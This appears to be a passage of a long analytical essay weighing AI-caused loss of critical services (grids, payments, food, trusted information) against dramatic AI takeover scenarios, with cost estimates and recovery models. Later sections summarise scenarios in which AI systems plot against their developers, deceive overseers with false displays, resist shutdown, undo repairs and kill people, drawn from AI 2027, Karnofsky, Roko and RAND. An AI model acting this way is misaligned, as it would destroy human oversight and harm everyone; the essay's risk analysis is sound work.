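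In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure has probably grown, and even a few uses could account for a large share of trading. But a severe financial crisis need not stop payments. In 2008 cards generally kept working, though banks failed and millions of people lost their jobs. Hinton's warning was about a different kind of event, a week without a financial system.

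### Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario

The best-known estimate of the harm from a payments failure comes from the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In their scenario, a cyberattack disables a major payment system and disrupts businesses around the world. Lloyd's (2023) estimates the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States and $470 billion in China.

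The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions, weighted by how likely each is. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and has a probability of 3.32%. The worst costs $16 trillion and has a probability of 0.12%. Lloyd's gives the middle version a probability of 0.50%, and its cost, *M*, follows from the average:

(3.32 × 2.2 + 0.50 × *M* + 0.12 × 16) ÷ 3.94 = 3.5,

so *M* is about $9 trillion. Most of the weight is on the mildest version, which is why the average is so much closer to it than to the worst.

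Lloyd's measures losses against a five-year GDP baseline, as its *Research methodology* explains. A later Lloyd's pandemic scenario (2024) equates $41.7 trillion with 6.4% of world GDP, which implies a baseline of roughly $650 trillion. On that basis, the payments attack would cost about 0.5% of world output over five years, and the worst version about 2.5%. If the whole $3.5 trillion loss fell in a single year, it would equal about 2.7% of that year's output and mean a serious recession.

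Losses in the worst version exceed Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe. But the model assumes a full recovery by the third year, so it isn't evidence that a collapse could be permanent. It also measures only money, and a week in which people can't buy insulin could reduce GDP by as much as a week in which they can't buy sofas.

Lloyd's says its probabilities cover the next five years, but it also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would have a 3.3% chance of happening in any one year and about a 16% chance over five. If the probabilities are annual, the expected loss over five years is about $700 billion, rather than the $140 billion that Lloyd's gives. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest, because it sells more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance.

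The attack would probably be difficult. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* points out that most payment companies use their own software and have few weak points in common. Card processing, stored data and lending between banks are also kept separate. An attacker would therefore need to be extremely sophisticated to bring them all down. AI could weaken this protection by making sophisticated attacks easier, or by giving payment companies a shared weakness if they all used the same model. Cloud computing has already created some shared weaknesses of this kind.

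### Losing the ability to tell true from false

People who lose access to information know it, as Tongans did when their phones didn't work, but people who can no longer tell true from false may have a perfect connection and notice nothing wrong.

There is good evidence that AI makes some fakes hard to recognise. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners who heard a real voice and an AI copy of it thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Criminals already profit from such fakes. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent them about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues.

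False news can also move markets, though so far only briefly. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value and recovered within minutes. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a much smaller dip. Both times people could quickly check the news with a source they trusted. In a scenario like Kasirzadeh's, there may be no such source by the time of the crisis.

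The harm to health is harder to establish. Loomba and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, randomly assigned people to see either false or accurate posts about vaccines. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false posts lowered the share who still said so by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States. But participants reported only their intentions, minutes after researchers showed them the posts.

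The harm a post does outside an experiment also depends on how many people see it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined the number of views with the effect of seeing a post in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*. They estimated that unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines reduced willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as misinformation flagged by fact-checkers did. Many of the unflagged posts accurately reported rare deaths, so a count of false posts would have missed most of the effect.

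Researchers could count deaths in the Iberian blackout because it had a start, an end and an ordinary April for comparison. A loss of trust has none of these because it builds up over years and affects nearly everyone at once, and people also distrust officials for good reasons. Suppose false stories reduce the share of people who obey a notice to boil their water from 90% to 85%. In a city of a million, 50,000 more people would drink unboiled tap water. Doctors would see a somewhat larger outbreak, but they could just as easily blame it on a late notice.

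## Judging whether a society could recover

However many people it kills, a loss of services is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers. Burton-White imagined a permanent loss but didn't explain why it would last, and evidence about the damage can't explain that. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own argument, including the failure to recover.

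Recovery could begin within minutes if staff can do the work by hand. Otherwise, people have to wait for engineers to restart the systems, which might take from a day to several years. In the worst case, people would have to feed themselves without electricity or industry and rebuild from there.

### Doing the work by hand

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to leave too few people who could manage without it. She wrote about industrial plants where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest work.

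An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and overcorrects, making it swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become a novice again. That operator will usually have to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs more skill than usual.

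Knowledge also fades, because people easily remember only what they use often and learn how a plant behaves mostly by running it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. If 40 operators at a power station learned on manual controls and two retire each year, none is left after 20 years. An operator who is out of practice can relearn the job and teach it to others. Once all the operators trained on manual controls have retired, the remaining staff have to learn the job from manuals, which may be stored on the computer that failed.

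Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also pointed out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Operators at one plant she knew of switched to manual control on the night shift unless a manager was there, which may have left them better prepared to take over if the automation failed.

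Measurements of skill loss from AI are rare. The best-known one comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it (795) and the three months after (648). The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with an uncertainty range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

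The study was not randomised, and each period lasted only three months. The patients may have differed between the periods, or something else may have changed at the same time. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

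| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors ended up about where they had started. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as steep as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but it covered only six doctors.

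So it isn't clear that a few months with AI make doctors worse, and these studies can't show what 20 years would do. The doctors also kept handling the camera and looking at the screen themselves, whereas the operator of an automated plant may do nothing for months. Even if the Polish result is right, patients were still examined, though less well. A society whose skills had declined by a fifth could still run its hospitals and pumps, though badly for a while.

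### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most other repairs depend on the grid. For example, water company staff who know how to run the system by hand can do little without power for the pumps. A grid that has gone down completely is difficult to restart because most large power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it generates anything, and it normally takes this electricity from the grid.

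To restart a grid, engineers begin with a power station that can start without outside electricity. This is often a hydroelectric plant, which needs little more than falling water, or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator. They send its output down a line to a larger station, which can then start its own equipment. They also connect some customers, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. If they connect too many at once, the generators slow down and disconnect automatically to prevent damage, and the engineers have to start again. When several separate sections of the grid are running steadily, the engineers synchronise and join them.

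Customers can be hard to reconnect even when a power plant is running. Suppose a 60-megawatt hydroelectric plant is near a town that normally uses 40 megawatts (the figures are invented). If engineers reconnect the whole town after a cold night without power, every heater and refrigerator switches on at once and demand reaches 80 megawatts, which is more than the plant can supply. The engineers therefore have to reconnect a few streets at a time and wait for the houses to warm up before adding more.

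Restarting a grid requires constant communication. Control room operators have to know which switches are open, tell each station how much to generate and warn crews before a line goes live. Grid companies often have their own communications networks for this, but the batteries at substations generally last for hours rather than weeks. Once they run out, somebody has to drive to each substation, work the switches by hand and report back by radio or satellite phone. A restart therefore gets harder the longer it is delayed. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day, with help from their neighbours, so their experience is of little use in judging whether a grid could be restarted after a month.

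A restart also needs undamaged equipment. Large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it near towns, are among the hardest parts to replace. Making one takes 12 to 24 months, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). Manufacturers often build each one for a particular site, so a utility may not be able to use a neighbour's spare. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and moving one takes special vehicles and a lot of planning.

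The wait of 12 to 24 months is also for an order placed in an ordinary year. If a country lost 200 large transformers and the world's factories could supply it with 50 a year (again invented figures), replacing them all would take at least four years. The factories need electricity too, so a worldwide blackout could stop them from making the parts needed to restore power.

How long an outage lasts depends largely on its cause. If software has only opened switches, or power stations have disconnected to avoid damage as they did in Spain, the transformers still work and a restart might take a day or two. An outage would last years only if a lot of equipment were physically damaged or something kept stopping engineers from restoring power.

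### Food without electricity or industry

If the grid stayed down for months, people would first have trouble moving and storing food, and later growing it. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) studied the first problem in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*. Their model links food supply to the power grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and they checked it against the 2019 Venezuelan blackouts.

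They then simulated a cyberattack that severely damaged the US grid. If recovery took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but sharing food fairly would probably still give everyone enough calories. If an electromagnetic pulse knocked out most of the continental United States and recovery took a year, famine could follow. This warning is much better founded than William Graham's claim that 90% of Americans would die, though less precise. The analysis is weakest on fair sharing, because a government would have to ration food across a continent with few working phones or payment systems. The Venezuelan blackouts were also far shorter than a year, so they are only a limited check on the worst case.

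Moersdorf and colleagues studied how a worldwide loss of electricity would affect farming. They used data on wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat, to estimate how yields vary with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then modeled the loss of those inputs in two stages.

In the first year, tractors keep running because the world's above-ground stock of diesel is about 1.3 times what farming uses in a year. But electric irrigation pumps stop, and the nitrogen fertiliser left in storage is about 12% of a normal year's use. From the second year, farmers have no machinery, pesticides or manufactured fertiliser. They work with cattle, one animal for every five hectares. The manure supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while an industrial corn farm may use well over 100.

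| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses are smallest in Africa, at about 26%, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%.

If a harvest falls by half, fewer than half the population could starve, because people can eat crops that would otherwise feed animals. Suppose a region grows 100 units of crops, of which people eat 60 and animals eat 40 (an invented split). After a 48% loss, it grows 52. If people slaughter most of the animals and eat the crops themselves, they have 87% as much plant food as before, though very little meat or milk. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people would do roughly this.

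They also think they probably underestimated the losses, partly because they had no suitable data on seeds, which many farmers buy new from large companies every year. An earlier study estimated that yields would drop by 60%. The model assumes that enough transport survives to deliver fuel and food, and that somebody can make ploughs and train cattle to pull them. Oddly, rice yields appear to rise without pesticides. That is probably a flaw in the data, but it also illustrates a limit of the model, which compares farms as they are today and includes none that suddenly lost their inputs.

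Some studies are more optimistic. Cole et al. (2016) conclude that farming without industry could feed everyone on earth several times over, and Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) find that nearly everyone's other needs, such as water, shelter and basic medicine, could be met in the short and medium term. Both describe what people could do if they knew how and organised themselves in time. People would have to learn quickly, because global food reserves normally last four to seven months. David Denkenberger also helped write the papers by Moersdorf and Blouin and their colleagues, so the agreement between these studies is not fully independent.

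### Whether survivors could rebuild

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, thinks extinction within a generation would be unlikely even if such a catastrophe killed most people. She considers three cases. The mildest kills half the world's population but leaves roads, buildings and power lines intact. The next kills 90%, with severe damage and a change in climate. The worst kills 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people. She thinks the odds of extinction pass 50% only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

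Survivors could live for between one and ten years on food and goods left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm, which Lewis Dartnell calls a grace period in his book *The Knowledge*. Rodriguez acknowledges that most people today have no idea how to farm, and that fit and well-supplied European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably. But between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already, and she expects that more than 50 million people would have the skills and resources to carry on without modern systems.

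Her other main argument is that survivors would be scattered. If there are *n* separate groups and each has a probability *q* of dying out, independently of the rest, then the probability that all of them die out is

*q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Rodriguez applies this to eight million survivors and assumes, very pessimistically, that each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that every group dies out |
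|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

The last two rows are less alarming than they look because they assume a 99% chance that practically nobody survives out of 100,000 or a million people, which she finds hard to believe. As few as 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the planet.

If critical systems did collapse in the mildest case, Rodriguez expects several tens of millions of people, under 1% of today's population, to survive in the long run by hunting, gathering and small-scale farming. So even if extinction is very unlikely, Burton-White's foragers could be a realistic picture of life after a full collapse. Rodriguez leaves aside whether survivors would remain at that level permanently, which is the most important question for Burton-White's scenario.

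There are reasons to think that a society could recover even from enormous losses. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that a loss of 99% would still leave 80 million people. That is about as many as lived in 2500 BC, and the survivors would also have libraries, tools and machines to copy. Hiroshima had some trains and water pumps running within days of the atomic bomb, and regained its population within a decade. But Hiroshima had the rest of Japan around it, and no city would have an intact country around it after a worldwide collapse. Recovery can also take much longer, as it did in Rome, which needed about 1,400 years to regain its peak population.

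The shortage of coal is a more serious problem. The first industrial societies burned coal that was easy to reach, and people have used up much of it. According to A Happier World, 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise without such coal, though they would probably manage eventually. Whether the population would grow back is also uncertain. A small population has fewer people to make discoveries. Industrialisation also began in only one place before it spread, so there is little historical evidence that it would happen again.

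Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in the book *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on the video that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be unrecoverable, but that neither can be ruled out. He is more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

A society that lost these services would start from a better position than in any of Rodriguez's cases, because nearly everyone would be alive on the first day and most buildings and machines would be undamaged. If nothing kept interfering with repairs, permanent collapse seems very unlikely.

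### If a misaligned system opposes the repairs

A storm doesn't return to knock down the lines that crews have just put up, but a capable misaligned system might. Suppose 60 substations are out of action and crews can repair 10 a week. After a storm, they finish in six weeks. If an opponent disables *d* substations a week while crews repair *r*, then clearing a backlog of *N* takes

*N* ÷ (*r* − *d*) weeks.

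Repairs would take 15 weeks if there were six new failures a week, and would never be finished if there were ten. If the region had food for only eight weeks, a 15-week repair would come too late. The usual time to restore a grid is therefore only a minimum for how long people would wait in this case.

Ukraine offers some evidence about making repairs under attack. From late 2022 Russia repeatedly struck the Ukrainian power grid, and crews kept repairing it. People endured long power cuts, but the attacks did not permanently disable the grid. However, Ukraine was fighting a human army, and it had allies who sent equipment.

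The calculation about scattered groups changes even more. It works because a drought in one valley doesn't cause a flood in another, and Rodriguez warns that it underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. A single opponent that could reach them all would be such a link. If *c* is the probability that it can and does destroy every group, the chance of extinction becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

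For 800 groups, setting *c* to 5% (an invented figure) raises the chance from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 20. Adding more groups then hardly reduces the risk, because almost all of it comes from the opponent.

Communications would also be less useful than after a storm, when an engineer who reaches the control room can trust what the staff there say. If the opponent might be able to imitate the control room, a working phone line could be worse than none. Staff would have to check important orders in person and inspect or replace the software on every computer before reconnecting it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both to control AI and to recover from a catastrophe, so one attack could weaken both.

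Restoring power could help the opponent, which needs electricity as much as hospitals do. A crew that reconnected a city might also reconnect a data centre the opponent uses. People might leave large parts of the grid off and run small, separate sections by hand. This would slow the recovery but leave the opponent with less electricity.

Other findings hold whoever the opponent is. Wheat needs nitrogen, a transformer takes many months to build, and an operator who has never run a plant by hand will run it badly. Stored food lasts just as long, provided people can reach it. Bainbridge's advice is more useful when the opponent is an AI, because software can't easily interfere with a valve that turns only by hand.

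Burton-White's argument lacks a reason why the loss would be permanent, and an AI system that actively opposed recovery would supply one. It would only have to keep undoing repairs, not kill everyone. But it would have to do so for decades while people tried to shut it down, and no AI system is known to have done this to a utility for even a week.

Withholding services also becomes less effective as people learn to live without them. An AI system has little left to switch off in a village that grows its own food, draws water from a well and has no electricity. It could keep such villages from ever rebuilding a national grid, but it would have to use force to stop them from farming.

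## Comparing service loss with dramatic scenarios

If an AI system withheld services and also used force to stop people from rebuilding, its campaign would look much like the dramatic scenarios, in which most of the harm comes from a direct attack on people. The best-known dramatic scenarios of recent years are more carefully constructed than the paper-clip thought experiment.

### Three arguments that AI could win a fight

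In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

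The book also tells a detailed disaster story, but only as an example, according to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A flaw in the story therefore doesn't refute the book's argument. To refute it, a reader would have to show that a much more intelligent opponent could find no way to win. This also makes the argument hard to test.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, tells one detailed story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research, and its system Agent-4 begins to plot against it. Researchers find only circumstantial evidence of this, and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself. The US government deploys the AI widely and builds robots for it. In the full ending, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote, the AI attacks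 with biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones kill the few survivors.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, also includes an ending in which people slow AI development and keep control. They say they are "not particularly attached" to their scenario, and they compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without superintelligence. He assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers,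 increasing their number to billions.

People could try to unplug the servers, so the AIs would need property where they were safe from shutdown. They might get it through human allies they had persuaded, deceived or threatened. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves their motives for later posts.

### Ordinary tools and a violent ending

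Roko's *Stuxnet, not Skynet* falls between service loss and the more dramatic scenarios. In it, an AI that advises a company secretly takes control of it, spreads to its rivals and encourages people to automate the economy. Human experts rely on screens that show false information, as Iranian technicians did during the Stuxnet attack. The scenario needs no nanotechnology or new physics. Roko thinks automating the economy would be hard and killing people would be comparatively easy.

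The story uses ordinary tools, but it is still a dramatic scenario because it ends with an attack by drones, robots or a virus. The attack kills people, and the AI needs the infrastructure mainly to keep operating without them.

Ordinary tools can also be harder to use than they sound. One reader claimed that any competent virologist could make a suitable virus. Another replied that nobody could know how a new virus would behave without testing it, perhaps on a large scale. The second reader also thought that killing 99% of people would be much harder than killing 90%.

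### What an AI would need to kill everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician studied the most extreme outcome, human extinction. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

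Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Engineered pathogens are a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild the population. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, but an AI could make the planet uninhabitable by secretly arranging the mass production of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide.

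To cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people. Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

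The study's obvious weakness is that it covered three known threats, and a very capable AI might find a fourth. Yudkowsky and Soares would certainly say so. The possibility of a weapon that nobody can describe is a reason for humility about RAND's answer, but it doesn't help estimate a probability.

A local blackout requires at most one of RAND's four conditions, control of a physical system, and a simple fault can cause a blackout without any AI. To cause a permanent worldwide loss of services, an AI would need to have the goal of prolonging the loss, control equipment in many countries, hide or defend itself while people tried to shut it down, and keep running without human labour. A small loss of services is therefore much easier to cause than extinction, but a lasting one is not obviously easier.

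| | Service loss | Dramatic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability required | Little for a local outage; a great deal for a permanent worldwide one | Control of weapons, laboratories or armies, and a way to survive afterwards |
| Need for intent | None for an outage; probably needed for permanence | Needed for extinction, according to Vermeer |
| Warning time | Years of visible dependence, then perhaps seconds | Ambiguous signs for months or years, then a sudden attack |
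| Evidence from past events | Many outages, none of them permanent | Wars and pandemics, none of them started by an AI |
| Likely deaths | From none to millions | From millions to everyone |
| Permanence | Unlikely unless something opposes recovery | Certain if everyone dies |

The row on warning time may overstate how much warning people would get in both kinds of scenario. People can see a country close its manual control rooms and not treat this as a warning, because each closure saves money. In *AI 2027*, researchers notice that something is wrong but are outvoted. Karnofsky and Christiano both expect AIs to behave until they think they can win together.

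Service loss has been more common than events as large as those in the dramatic scenarios, but it has killed a much smaller share of people. Power cuts happen somewhere every day, but even the months without services after Hurricane Maria killed only about 0.09% of Puerto Ricans. The Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans, according to figures that Stix and colleagues use, and Europe still recovered. Karnofsky similarly thinks the world wars did not bring civilisation very close to collapse. He would probably still be working to help people in poor countries if AI's greatest dangers were things like unemployment and propaganda.

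### Where infrastructure ranks by cost

Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted twelve loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Two involve infrastructure. In one, AI systems that manage electricity impose widespread blackouts. In the other, a security system locks out its human administrators, and operations at hospitals and ports become very slow.

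| Scenario | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each |
| A pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of people | $120 trillion |
| People shut down an automated economy like Critch's production web | $16.7 trillion |
| A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| A security system paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion |
| Blackouts in the United States and European Union | $2.26 trillion |

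Infrastructure disruption ranks well below extinction and the worse pandemic, and about level with the milder one. The $13.3 trillion figure comes from scaling up two hurricanes, Sandy and Maria, to the whole United States. Its range is $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, so its place just below the milder pandemic means little. For the blackouts, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand would go unmet for three months, and valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000.

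The ranking is also less informative about persistence than the graph suggests, because both axes use the same dollar estimate. A costly event that ended in a month would appear more persistent than a cheaper one that lasted for decades. The estimate for the worse pandemic values each life lost at $50,000. At that value, 10 million deaths from a blackout would add only $0.5 trillion to its cost, so someone who cares mainly about deaths would need a different ranking. The ranking also includes no estimate of how likely any of the scenarios is.

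### Whether mundane means more probable

Many people would say that service loss matters more despite its lower cost because it is more likely. One argument for this is that a takeover requires a long chain of events. Suppose it takes ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has a probability of

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11.

Every step is likely, and yet the story as a whole has only an 11% chance of coming true.

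This is a good objection to anyone who is confident in a particular story, but a weak one against takeover in general, because an AI that failed at one step might try something else. Suppose four of the ten steps have no substitute, such as somebody building a misaligned system in the first place. For each of the other six, the AI has two independent methods, and each method works 80% of the time. Both methods fail only 4% of the time, so the probability becomes

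0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.96<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.32.

With unlimited alternatives for those six steps it would approach 41%, but it could never go higher, because the four essential steps still have to happen. Karnofsky's case relies heavily on alternatives. If human allies refuse to help, the AIs might fake their work records or use military equipment they already operate. RAND's four conditions are more like the essential steps, and a sceptic would do better to attack those than to count the twists in a story. (The 80% figures are invented, and real methods would often fail together for the same reason.)

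A loss of services could also start in several ways, with a failure in the power grid, the phone network or a company that supplies software to both. This makes a serious outage almost certain eventually. But the loss is permanent only if people never restore the services, and having more ways for an outage to start does little to make that more likely.

People who call service loss more probable than dramatic scenarios are often comparing a blackout with the end of the world. A fair comparison holds the outcome fixed. An outage that kills a thousand people is far more probable than an AI takeover, but that doesn't show that permanent collapse is also more probable than a takeover. If Burton-White's scenario ends with AI in charge, it is one kind of AI takeover, so it can't be more probable than AI takeover in general.

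A reader commenting on Roko's post drew a related distinction between forecasting what will probably happen and making what engineers call an exploratory design, which shows only that something could work, often on assumptions that hardly anyone expects to hold. Roko's story and the comment below it are both easier to defend as exploratory designs than as forecasts.

### A ranking that depends on who counts

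Even if the probabilities were known, people could disagree about which scenario was worse. The figures in the following example are invented. A severe loss of services has a 10% chance of happening this century and would kill 100 million people, after which society would recover. Extinction has a 0.1% chance and would kill all eight billion people. If humanity survives, another 100 billion people will live in later centuries.

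| | Service loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability this century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths this century | 10 million | 8 million |
| Future people who would never live | None | 100 billion |
| Expected loss with future people included | 10 million | 108 million |

Service loss is slightly worse if only deaths this century count. Once future people count equally, extinction is more than ten times as bad.

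The first result reverses if the probability of extinction exceeds 0.125%, and many people who work on AI would put it far higher. At 5%, extinction would cause 400 million expected deaths, forty times as many as service loss. Extinction has to be very unlikely, not just less likely than a blackout, for service loss to rank first on this measure.

The second result depends on whether society recovers. If society had a 1% chance of never recovering from the loss of services, and the future would then be as empty as after extinction, service loss would add another 100 million expected lives lost, making the two scenarios about equal.

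Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, challenge the view that extinction risk must take priority once future generations count. They show that in standard population models, other ways of helping people can also have lasting effects. In the example, if the population never made up for the 100 million deaths, every later generation would be 1.25% smaller, and 1.25 billion future people would never live. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of 125 million, which would again rank service loss first. It is uncertain whether populations behave this way, since they have often recovered after disasters.

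Some people would reject the exercise because they don't think a person who never exists has lost anything, but they could still care a good deal about unlikely catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare futures ranging from extinction to abundance by their effect on total welfare, and conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety.

### Spending on lost industry or on AI safety

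In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to compare how much an extra dollar would improve humanity's long-term future if spent on preparing for the loss of industry or on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The preparations would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million and include backup shortwave radios, tested instructions for farming without industry, and government plans.

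The first of the two models combines Denkenberger's estimates with a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The second uses Anders Sandberg's estimates. The first three rows below give averages.

| | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing nearly all industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
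| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if that happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that the preparations would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Confidence that the next dollar does more good than a dollar for AI safety | Over 99% | 99% |
| Confidence that the last dollar of the programme does | 88% | 50% |

Confidence in the next dollar is high largely because so little had been spent on these preparations. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent. They put direct spending at under $100,000, so the next dollar does about 300 times as much good as the 30 millionth. For AI safety, they considered a dollar added to an expected $3 billion. In a preprint of the paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, they say that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money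 in total.

Some of the other inputs are questionable. A yearly chance of 0.3% comes to about 26% over a century, which is high for an event that has never happened. The poll offered wide ranges, and anyone who chose 10% to 100% counted as answering 30%. Still, AI safety became the better use of the next dollar on average only when Denkenberger and colleagues set seven inputs in the first model, or four in Sandberg's, to pessimistic values at the same time.

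Denkenberger works for a group that studies how to feed people after such disasters, so he has an interest in the answer, although he and his colleagues publish their assumptions. The paper mainly considers industry lost to solar storms, nuclear explosions high above the ground, pandemics and cyberattacks. It supports spending on backup radios, but doesn't address whether a misaligned AI would sooner cut off the power or release a virus.

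### When one kind leads to the other

Someone replied to Burton-White that the collapse he described would only be temporary. The AI would keep going once people lived in small bands, and it probably wouldn't leave them alone for long anywhere they could survive. They would be like chimpanzees, but without laws to protect them. Roko writes that humans have killed 80% of chimpanzees in about a century, mainly through habitat destruction, poaching and disease. Nobody set out to exterminate them. Surviving foragers might similarly lose their land to data centres and power plants.

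The reply assumes that the AI no longer needs people. If it still needed them, it would stop running soon after the services failed, and the foragers could rebuild unopposed. Otherwise, it might well displace them. People would be unlikely to go on foraging indefinitely in either case, because that would require an AI that survives, keeps them from rebuilding, and has no use for anything else they have.

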